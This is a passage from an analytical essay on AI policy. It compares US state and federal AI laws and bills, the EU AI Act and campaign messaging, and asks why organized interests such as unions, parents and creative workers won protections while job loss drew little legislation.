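| Illinois's rules on AI in employment, in force since January 2026 | Discrimination, a present harm | Law |
| New York's question about automation on layoff notices, 2025 | Lost jobs | In force |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Mostly present harms, with added duties for the most capable models | Law, in stages |

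The accord commits six companies to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). President Trump signed it three weeks after Coxon's post, and the headlines may have hastened a policy that was already under way. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary system giving the government early access to top models, as Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

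Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to addressing concerns about loss of control. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

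Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill in September to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill's definitions would cover existing systems.

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI law in April 2021, before ChatGPT and most of the public alarm about AI. Its draft focused on AI in hiring, policing, credit and public services. Legislators added duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release, and the later code of practice for the most capable models covers loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. The EU therefore began regulating present harms when there was little press coverage, but addressed catastrophic risk only after coverage had grown. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk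 uses, which contain most of the law's protection against discrimination.

### Which interests were organized

Public support can't explain why some AI risks led to laws and others didn't. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that about eight in ten Americans wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers, and about as many wanted it to prioritize keeping AI under human control. Yet nearly all recent federal proposals concern control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that concern about jobs was bipartisan, but Americans had little confidence in either party to manage AI.

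Job loss is the clearest example of an AI risk that has drawn headlines but not laws to prevent it. New York's question on layoff notices only collects information. The rules on hiring software forbid discrimination, but an employer can follow them and still replace a whole department with software. In 2025 California's legislature passed a bill, with strong union support, to limit firing and discipline by software, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

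Workers who fear AI may also be slow to demand a political remedy. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found in focus groups that people cared deeply about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* found that people in Europe who expect AI to replace workers are less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology. This is an association in data from 37,079 people in 38 countries, so it may be that people who are already discontented expect worse of AI.

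Creative workers have won more protection from AI than most workers. The recording industry backed a 2024 Tennessee law against unauthorized copies of a singer's voice, and the actors' union backed New York's 2025 law requiring advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers. Screenwriters got their protection by striking. These groups had unions or trade bodies, famous members and easy access to the press. Phone agents are far more numerous but had much less organization, fame and access to the press.

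Access to the press didn't always get campaigners the laws they wanted. Britain's newspapers gave their front pages to the "Make It Fair" campaign, but Parliament passed the data bill in June 2025 without the copyright protections the newspapers wanted. Ministers did back away from the copyright opt-out as their preferred plan, so the campaign may have had some effect.

Parents have had more success with far less money. Bereaved parents spoke at hearings and sued chatbot companies, and few politicians wanted to argue against them. The laws they obtained also cost the companies relatively little. Victims of sexual deepfakes had similar advantages and the support of First Lady Melania Trump. Reporters covered these cases widely, but the families brought many of them to light.

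AI companies and their investors mostly organized against binding rules. Congress has passed no general AI law, but the companies and investors failed to stop states from legislating. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes two failed attempts by Republican leaders to attach a ban on state AI regulation to must-pass bills. The Senate rejected the first by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. The Institute for Family Studies, the conservative group that published the report, surveyed almost 6,200 people, mostly in Republican-leaning states, and found that most supported strong regulation. The group's opposition shows that the companies also had opponents outside the left and AI safety groups.

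Some campaigners who fear catastrophe have concluded that they should emphasize other issues. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy groups and a campaign agency, asked 1,063 Americans to choose the most and least compelling messages from random sets of four, drawn from a pool of 18. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction scored lowest. The test ran in October 2025, almost a year before Coxon's post, so messages about extinction might do better now.

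The paper begins with the possibility of human extinction but recommends building support for AI rules around jobs and children. That advice is sensible for a campaign, and worries about jobs and children are legitimate. But if safety groups follow it, their public emphasis will become a poor guide to what they fear most, because a researcher who counted their statements about unemployment would be measuring what had tested well with voters.
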